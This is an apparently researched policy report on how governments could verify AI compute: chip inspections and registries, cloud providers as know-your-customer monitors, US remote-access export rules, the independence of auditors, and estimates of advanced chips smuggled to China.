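| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 |

They expect this order to secure most chips quickly. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, and fit it to data on known AI supercomputers. Those data can't include successfully hidden clusters, so the real proportion of chips in small or secret places may be higher.

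Each government would search its own territory through compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with data center technicians and, if necessary, police work. Other governments would check the results with satellite images, electricity data, whistleblowers and samples of the sales records. They might also visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses about as much power as a large data center, which could easily be disguised as one.

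Scher and colleagues call centralization "currently the only feasible option" short of destroying the chips, because the security features of today's chips are too weak for inspectors to monitor them remotely. They cite an estimate that chips with strong enough features would take two to five years to develop. So even in this draft, centralization makes up for missing technology, and governments might be able to relax it later.

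Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare requires governments to consolidate chips, while seven include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten include consolidation in the system they consider technically sufficient, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility at once if monitoring fails.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. They also accept that an authoritarian government could misuse centralized AI infrastructure, but think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of that kind.

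### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart, who also treat centralization as useful, argue that inspectors should mainly follow chips from the factory rather than search for data centers. They think a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips fairly easily because it draws only about 6 megawatts, the power used by 5,500 American homes. They also expect training across distant sites to become practical for a government willing to pay more, perhaps 30% in their example.

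Searching for data centers would also turn up many that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to other work. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

In the simplest version of inspections, governments declare where their AI chips are, and inspectors count the chips and enter them in a registry. Cameras and exit checks then help keep the chips from leaving. Inspectors return from time to time and look for a random sample of the registered chips.

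Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small sample. Suppose a country has declared 20 million chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them, or one in 4,000. If inspectors look for 12,000 declared chips chosen at random, the probability that at least one is missing from its registered place is 1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^12,000, or about 95%.

Inspectors would need to check the same number of chips whether the chips are in a hundred buildings or twenty thousand, but they would have to travel to far more sites in the second case. With a hundred large sites, they would check about 120 chips at each. With twenty thousand sites of a thousand chips each, they would have to visit about 9,000 sites. This fits Scher and Thiergart's view that centralization helps inspectors because of where the chips are, whoever owns or uses them. They suggest tax incentives for universities and startups that put their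 chips in large shared data centers.

Video could save inspectors some travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists two relatively established ways to check that exported chips are where they should be: remote video inspection and a live walkthrough in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. The paper presents these export checks as a trial run for future AI agreements.

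Tracking chips from the factory is diplomatically complicated because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which isn't likely to join a treaty as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A registry also can't track chips that never entered it, such as smuggled ones.

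Scher and Thiergart write that, if everything goes well, inspectors might need to watch only the 50 largest data centers in the world. They think inspectors will more likely need to monitor much more than that, especially as time passes.

### Which kinds of check need few owners

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how governments could check large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of chips running for months. They describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle be enough alone, so using several gives protection if one fails.

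| Layer | How it works | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Few chip designers |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Few clusters |
| Physical sensors | Devices measure power use and other signals to see whether declared work explains them | Few clusters |
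| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely and privately | Many staff who know what is happening |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Many staff who know what is happening |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal violations | Strong intelligence agencies |

All of these layers could work with many chip owners, but having only a few would make some layers cheaper. A company that runs fifty data centers can negotiate one set of terms for all of them and install the same equipment in each. The precise versions of network taps and sensors may require one device per chip, or millions in total. Inspectors could use one per server rack if they accepted larger errors.

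Researchers have since proposed a simpler arrangement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes monitoring at the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world, so the amount of equipment would depend mostly on the number of data centers. The method gives evidence only about declared clusters and does not cover finding undeclared ones.

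The layers of inspection that rely on staff work best when many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Those numbers are encouraging, but a company could give forbidden work to a small group of trusted people, and that group could be even smaller if AI writes most of the laboratory's code.

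To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues rely partly on random checks of who has held each chip and where, from manufacture to destruction. They regard visits to suspicious buildings as a supplement, because someone could disguise a data center, build it underwater, or spread the work over many small sites.

They do suggest concentrating AI hardware, but by country rather than by owner. Governments would use export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative countries, so that fewer governments have to agree to inspections. This would not require the hardware in each country to have only a few owners.

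### Secret and military work

The largest owners also do work that governments don't want foreigners to see. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. Inspectors who focus on the largest owners will therefore soon run into military secrets. They will also run into the trade secrets of rival AI developers who rent from the same company.

Article VII of the draft agreement would let the technical body use more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, though they admit that some countries might see it as unfair. It would also give violators a reason to use sensitive sites. If inspectors catch 80% of violations at ordinary sites but only 20% at sensitive ones, a government that can use either can limit its risk of being caught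 to 20%, however many ordinary sites the inspectors visit.

Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in military facilities because it could make verification much harder. Governments could also keep AI chips apart from other computers, as Article V encourages, so that inspectors have no reason to go near a classified network. Scher and colleagues concede that this may not be worth the effort, since operators often house both in the same building.

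*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends limiting inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. The paper notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years. Under the agreements reached in the early 1970s, each side checked the other with satellites and intelligence instead.

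### How nuclear inspectors cope with many sites

Nuclear inspection shows that an inspectorate can cope with a large number of sites. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in countries with safeguards agreements. In 2023 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at such places, according to NEI Magazine, a trade publication. Scher and colleagues compare their plan to the agency's monitoring of more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

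Fifty AI inspections a year would give each of Synergy's 1,360 hyperscaler data centers a 3.7% chance of a visit, while 3,000 would be enough to visit each one twice. For large data centers, more inspections can therefore make up for a lack of concentration. This doesn't work for very small clusters, because 3,000 visits among 30,000 sites would still reach only a tenth of them each year. An agreement with a limit as low as 16 chips therefore needs to bring chips together at fewer sites, though they can still belong to as many owners as before.

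Inspectors can deal with many companies too. The British authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention contacts about 350 organisations a year for information on their chemical activities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Companies and universities that work with the relevant chemicals must also open their sites to international inspectors. One medium-sized country therefore already handles far more organisations than the handful that own most AI chips.

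The comparison with nuclear material is weaker when inspectors want to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in under three hours, and two visits a year would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors would need equipment or people on site all the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

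The IAEA supplements its visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators go further and station two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, 60 data centers would need 120 inspectors and 1,360 would need 2,720, so inspecting this closely would cost much less with fewer sites.

A more serious difference is that the United States and China, which have received about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, are both nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA inspects the five recognised nuclear-weapon states under "voluntary offer" agreements (Energy Jobline, 2025), in which each state decides which facilities to make available. Full nuclear inspection, in which a state must declare all its nuclear material, applies to countries without nuclear weapons. It is therefore poor evidence that the two largest holders of AI chips would accept similar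 duties.

START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, is a closer precedent. It led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, between rivals that had good reason to distrust each other. But the governments controlled the weapons being inspected, whereas private companies own most AI data centers. Each government would need a law requiring its companies to let foreign inspectors in. The United States passed one for chemical sites in 1998.

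## Cloud providers as monitors of their customers

Cloud providers run their data centers every day, while an inspector might visit only twice a year. They already know who rents their chips, how many and for how long, because they have to bill their customers. Some researchers therefore want governments to make cloud providers check their customers and report suspicious ones, as banks do to catch money launderers. The United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of companies that can rent out enough chips to train a leading AI model, so its government would have far fewer companies to supervise than it does in banking.

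A regulatory intermediary is a private firm that governments use to check or enforce others' compliance with rules. Airlines act as intermediaries when they verify passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse to let certain people board. Cloud providers already play this role for child sexual abuse material, which various laws require them to detect and report.

### What happened with banks

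American banks must identify their customers and the ultimate owners of any company that opens an account. They must look harder at risky customers, keep watching them, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

An arrangement like this works if the firm can see the conduct, can stop it, and loses more by helping a rule-breaker than by refusing. Banks can see and block payments, so the doubt is whether they have enough incentive to do so. Suppose a bank would earn $1 million from a customer it suspects, and the government has a 5% chance of finding out. The penalty must exceed $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million, for refusing to be more profitable than helping.

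Egan and Heim (2023) recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, so customers split large sums across days and accounts. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime in itself.

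When governments use banks as monitors, the banks pay most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave the Treasury unit that oversees them $229 million, less than 1% of that amount.

The incentive is harder to get right for cloud providers than for most banks, because the largest cloud customers sign contracts worth billions of dollars. At the same 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to outweigh a contract that brings in $1 billion of profit. Concentration among AI developers makes this worse, since a provider that turns away one of the few very large customers may not find another.

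### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides a cloud provider's work as a monitor into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects customers' models from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, keep customers' work separate and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues think these measures stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly not well-funded government hackers. AI developers who rent from the same provider all benefit from its spending on security.

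Record keeping needs the least new effort because providers already store usage data for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. The law would mainly have to specify what they keep and for how long. After an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who trained the model that caused it. Officials could also use anonymized totals to see how computing power is spread across the economy.

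A provider acting as a verifier has to compare what customers claim with what they do. If a developer says it used the chips it rented to train several small models, which no rule covers, the provider can check whether the pattern of use fits that account or looks more like one large run. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. In most cases the provider would keep the details to itself and contact the regulator only about a suspected violation.

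As an enforcer, a provider could withhold chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. It could also slow a suspicious job while someone investigates, or close the account. Closing an account is easy and routine, but shutting down a particular model is much harder because the provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running.

### What the records reveal

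Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read others' privacy policies to establish what data they hold:

| Data | Do providers have it? | What it helps to establish | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
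| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the customer is training or running a model, and roughly how much compute that takes | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The same, more precisely | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
| Code and training data | No | Which model, which data, which safety tests | The provider cannot see it in the first place |

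Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format that developers often use for training. The customer could perform at most 20,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million, or about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. But chips rarely run at full speed. At 34% of peak, a figure Heim and colleagues use in their own estimate, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^25. A provider can therefore use billing records to rule out a large training run, but not to prove that one took place.

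The customer could also train for 30 days with one provider and then move the half-finished model to another for the remaining 30, so that neither provider's total reaches the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since providers should ask about a rental of 20,000 linked chips even if it is short.

A provider can look for typical signs that distinguish training from everyday use. As of 2024, a large training run kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produced regular patterns of traffic between them, and exchanged little data with the internet. In research, programs that sort jobs by such signs have reached about 95% accuracy on more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues warn that the test conditions were tidier than those in real data centers and that even a 5% error rate may be too high.

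Concern about false alarms is justified. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs that the law covers, and its monitoring program misclassifies 5% of each kind. The program would flag 19 of the 20 covered runs and 499 other jobs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. The provider would need to narrow its search first, for example to customers using thousands of linked chips, and then ask those customers questions before reporting any of them to the regulator.

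A provider can't check whether a model was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, or whether a developer ran the safety tests it reported, without opening the customer's files. The Biden order had a separate reporting duty for models trained mainly on such sequences. Providers' contracts generally forbid them to look at these files, and customers with valuable models would leave if they did.

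One possible way around this is confidential computing, in which the chip hides a customer's code and data even from the owner of the machine but can produce a statement about them that outsiders can trust. A developer could then prove that it had run a certain test without revealing the model. Researchers have not fully validated the method for this purpose. Until they do, confidential computing may make monitoring harder, because some providers, as Egan and Heim point out, sell it precisely so that they can't see what their customers are doing.

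### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

Egan and Heim would limit identity checks to customers who use about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. This threshold would have covered only a handful of customers. They want the government to review it regularly as algorithms improve.

A customer above the threshold would have to give the provider its registration documents and identify its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers and ask what the compute was for. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because their funding was unclear, they had strong ties to a country of concern, or they had asked for far more compute than today's best models need. The government could order the provider to pause or end the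 service.

Nobody knows in advance exactly how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any customer that reaches it without having passed the checks. They expect borderline cases to be rare. Most customers use a tiny fraction of the threshold, and those who need thousands of linked chips have to order them through a sales team, which gives the provider time to ask questions.

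Egan and Heim also see an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can switch off rented access at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip once it has left the country. For this reason they opposed a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese companies, which they thought would push those companies towards suppliers that the United States can't monitor.

The obvious way for a customer to evade monitoring is structuring, which means dividing a large project among providers. A concentrated market helps counter this because the customer has few providers to choose from, and those few could share information. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, though. Egan and Heim point to official US guidance that allows companies to share warnings about cyberattacks, and to a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their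 lists without revealing the rest.

Egan and Heim are less confident about enforcement. Microsoft was among the first to call for KYC in AI, which makes cooperation more likely but also means that the regulator might learn about the industry from the companies it regulates. Egan and Heim recommend bringing in outside researchers and paying employees who report violations.

### American rules since 2021

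In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify who was opening accounts with them, as a measure against hackers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement that providers report any foreign customer that trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to put both requirements into effect, which would also have covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

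The proposal had large gaps. American developers would report their own training runs, and the order did not provide for checking those reports against the provider's records. The government could make a provider cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but had no explicit authority over a foreign customer training a dangerous model. A federal advisory committee had also objected that checking every foreign customer's identity, regardless of use, would do little against hackers while harming privacy and American companies' sales.

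The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) license and punish remote use of controlled chips, which the bureau had not treated as an export. The Senate had not passed the act when BIS acted alone in November.

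The new BIS rule requires a licence for chips headed to data centers that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies, and it applies know-your-customer (KYC) requirements through the supplier. A company that sells advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center has to obtain records of how that data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead with the sale, National Law Review reports. The restrictions apply to companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

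Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it can't escape the rule by avoiding the question. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For a company whose business is renting out Nvidia chips, losing access to new ones could be far worse than a fine. This threat is the strongest incentive that any of the American measures gives suppliers to refuse a customer, and it exists only because so few companies design the chips.

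The rule also sets a condition that providers may be unable to verify. It exempts computing that a Chinese customer uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products to shoppers. Using the exemption requires notifying BIS, but a provider that sees only power use and traffic would struggle to confirm that the customer runs nothing else. It would have to rely largely on what the customer told it.

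Customers could also evade the limit by splitting their rentals among providers, which is known as structuring. The limit is roughly 750 H100s, and it applies to each data center or group of "linked" data centers, meaning ones whose networks let them work as a single unit. A Chinese company could rent 740 H100s from each of ten unconnected firms. This would be a poor way to train a leading model, because 740 H100s would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations at full speed, and fifteen months at 34% of their peak. But each group of chips could answer users' questions well on its own, so the limit is much easier to evade for running models than for training them.

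It is unclear whether the rule will survive in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS's press release (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government. BIS also maintains that a 2023 ban on chips "for an entity" based in China always covered chips that such an entity only rented, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on past deployments contestable.

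Congress may settle the question. Its leaders cleared three bills for the annual defence act, which Eastland notes has passed every year for half a century. Under the latest version of one, the AI Overwatch Act, companies could no longer sell top-end chips to China or let users there rent them remotely, and the ban would have no end date, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Another, the Chip Security Act, deals with tracking where chips are. Nvidia already requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

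All these measures concern foreign customers or chips that leave the country. None of them would make an American provider check an American developer, although a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if it were trained in the United States. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wanted to extend KYC to domestic customers, which they thought would probably require a new law.

### Rules in other countries

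The EU's AI Act does not require cloud providers to confirm what AI developers report. Owners of European data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and other operating figures. These reports give officials a partial list of sites and owners but do not identify customers. When Egan and Heim reviewed other governments' positions in 2023, Britain was wary of placing burdens on AI companies and Japan saw no need for further regulation.

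Foreign providers may therefore check their customers mainly because American suppliers demand it. This gives the United States wide reach, but it may also make customers distrust American technology. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work on request. A customer in a third country may reasonably fear that any provider that collects information for safety will have to pass it to a government for other purposes.

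Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some information with Washington. They also propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that don't meet them. The United States could sell advanced chips only to countries that meet the new body's standard. This restriction would work only while the United States and its allies keep their lead in chips, and some governments might prefer to attract AI companies with looser checks.

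### When the provider is also the developer

Banks can monitor their customers tolerably well partly because they don't usually own them. The largest AI developers have much closer ties to their compute providers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI used just over half of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025. All three get most of their compute from a parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs, but largely from companies that have invested in them.

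The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a staff report in January 2025 on cloud providers' investments in AI developers. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The investors gained a financial stake in the developers, rights to some of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff also noted that the investors could obtain sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

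A stake like this weakens a provider's incentive to enforce a rule. Suppose a provider earns $500 million from renting chips to a developer and owns a quarter of it. Stopping an unreported training run would delay the developer's next model and cut the developer's value by $8 billion. A provider with no stake would lose at most the $500 million in rent, but this one would also lose $2 billion on its shares. If the chance of being caught ignoring the run were 5%, the penalty needed to make the provider act would rise from $10 billion without the stake to $50 billion with it.

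However, a provider that has invested in a developer would also lose a great deal if the developer's violation became public or caused a disaster, so it would want to stop the violation early if it expected the truth to come out. A provider that develops its own models avoids the secrecy problems described above because it can read its own code. Google, for example, doesn't need to guess from power readings whether DeepMind is training a model. But in that case, no separate company has its own records and a reason to disagree.

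Heim and colleagues say that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They insist that a company must not escape the rules by calling its use "internal". They recommend extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licensing providers only if they are independent enough from their customers. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

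AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short post from an AI research group, gives a reason to treat two kinds of concentration differently. Horizontal integration means that few firms compete at one step of the supply chain, and vertical integration means that one firm controls several steps. The post describes a hypothetical chain with one chip company, one company that trains models, one that collects data, and so on. Any one of them could slow the others down if it became alarmed, because the others would have no competitor to turn to. If a single company controlled every step, any slowdown would depend on that company's caution.

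AI Impacts makes this argument about companies that might choose to slow AI development, but much of it also applies to governments that want to monitor that development. If a few independent providers served every developer, a regulator would have few monitors to supervise, and a developer refused by one provider would struggle to find another. If the same company owns more than one step, there is no second set of records. However, the argument omits that a provider with no stake in a developer may still be afraid to report it if that developer accounts for most of the provider's sales.

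Five companies hold most of the AI chips, which should make them easy to supervise, but they also own or have invested in the developers that a regulator most wants to watch. The case for using cloud providers as monitors is strongest for mid-sized and foreign customers and weakest for the leading American laboratories.

### What checking customers costs

A rule on compute can increase concentration because some of its costs are the same for every company, which makes them harder for small providers to bear. The November rule was 132 pages long, and a provider with thirty employees has to read as much of it as Amazon does.

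Suppose compliance costs every provider $4 million a year for lawyers, screening software and staff. A small provider that rents out 2,300 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each earns about $40 million a year, so compliance takes 10% of its revenue. A provider with a thousand times as many chips earns about $40 billion and spends 0.01% of it on compliance. If the small provider's profit margin was 8% before this expense, it now operates at a loss.

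Suppose a market has five large providers with 16% each and four small ones with 5% each. Its score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 5 × 16² + 4 × 5² = 1,380. If a rule meant to supervise the market causes the four small firms to close, and the large ones divide their customers equally, the score rises to 5 × 20² = 2,000, above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

This example probably exaggerates the effect. Much of the work depends on the number of customers, and a small provider has fewer to check. Small providers could also pay a specialist to do the checks, as many small businesses do for payroll.

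A high threshold would spare small providers most of the cost. Under a scheme like Egan and Heim's, the small provider in the example would almost never need to run a full check. One customer would have to use all 2,300 chips for about ten months, at 34% of their peak, to reach the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations that outside estimates give for GPT-4. Heim and colleagues likewise expect little effect on competition because their proposals cover only providers that can support very large AI projects. The November rule's limit of 750 H100s is much lower and does affect small foreign providers, at least those with customers from restricted countries. Providers without such customers still have to show their suppliers that they have none.

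Low thresholds catch more evasion but cost small firms more, which can increase concentration, so a government has to decide how much concentration it will accept for better coverage. Concentration caused by compliance costs also appeals to regulators because they would have fewer firms to oversee, and large providers have a commercial reason to favour rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

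### Who audits, and who pays

If providers can't be trusted to check their own laboratories, outsiders have to do it. In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft bill that would require the largest AI developers to undergo third-party audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft also treats auditors as intermediaries, and the same questions apply to them.

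No official count exists of organisations that could audit a leading developer, partly because no federal licence defines the job. Few have the staff to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. METR, an American nonprofit, relies on donations, and taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. Both usually depend on developers for access to models before release, so a developer that disliked a finding could make the next test harder to carry out.

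A law that required audits would create paying customers, but not many. Two audits a year for each of five developers is only ten audits. If three firms shared the work, the market would score at least 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and some of them would have only one or two clients. An auditor with two clients would lose about half its income if one left, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient.

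Accounting firms have far more clients, but their audits can still fail. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million in a year, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved its misleading accounts. Andersen's own collapse left four large firms to audit nearly all of America's biggest companies. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled rather than bring charges that might have destroyed it. A regulator with three AI auditors would find it even harder to close one.

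Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more reliable. Esther Duflo and other economists ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories then cut their pollution. A government could similarly fund AI audits with a levy on developers, but random assignment needs enough qualified auditors.

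## Computing power outside the largest firms

Cloud providers and auditors can check only the computing that passes through them. The five hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the rest, roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents, belonged to others. A rule that binds a few firms could miss a lot of activity, either because chips leave the firms' control or because developers no longer need the firms.

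Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that the United States has barred from China, yet smugglers have brought more than a few of them into the country. This suggests that control over a small number of firms is not enough to control who gets the chips.

### How many chips smugglers moved

The most detailed public estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Every smuggled chip is diverted from the legitimate supply chain outside China and then sold to a user inside China. Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each step. If both methods were perfect, the totals would match.

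| | Diversion | Resale |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and news investigations of particular cases | Reporters' counts of sellers in China and the size of their orders |
| Biggest unknown | Share of smuggling that anyone detected | Number of sellers and how much each one sells |
| Median (H100-equivalents) | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% interval | 180,000–1.6 million | 230,000–2.3 million |

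The diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted this figure down because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then up because some smuggling goes undetected.

Most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling comes from the share that investigators and journalists detected, as a rough calculation shows. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two biggest cases reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000, and its assumption that reports are about 80% accurate reduces that to about 153,000. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of all smuggling was detected, which gives a total of 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million and a rate of 80% only 190,000, which are nearly the ends of Epoch AI's own interval.

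Nobody has measured how often chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess on research into detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), partly because catching one regular smuggler exposes earlier deals. It gives the plausible range as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so sellers look for customers openly and reporters can find them. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own supply.

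Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same few news investigations and probably count some of the same chips.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that number, simulated smuggling in 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 194,000 to 1.3 million). Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more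 of the newest, most powerful chips.

The three estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI also took much of its resale method from CNAS. They are sensitive to single events. For example, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced one large case.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check on the scale of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the two largest diversion cases, the difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large is consistent with the other evidence that smuggling is substantial.

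### Where the chips went missing

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations. One concerns Supermicro, a California server maker, and the other Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rented chips to Chinese firms.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three.

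Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy, but the amount that reached China is still only alleged. Prosecutors say most of the servers went there, but they give a figure for only $510 million worth. They also accuse Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer sent to inspect servers that had already left for China. Inspectors can therefore be misled even when they visit in person.

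Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data in a Bloomberg investigation that Thairath summarises. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips became visible because a single supplier could count one customer's chips across several sites. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage or at other sites, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

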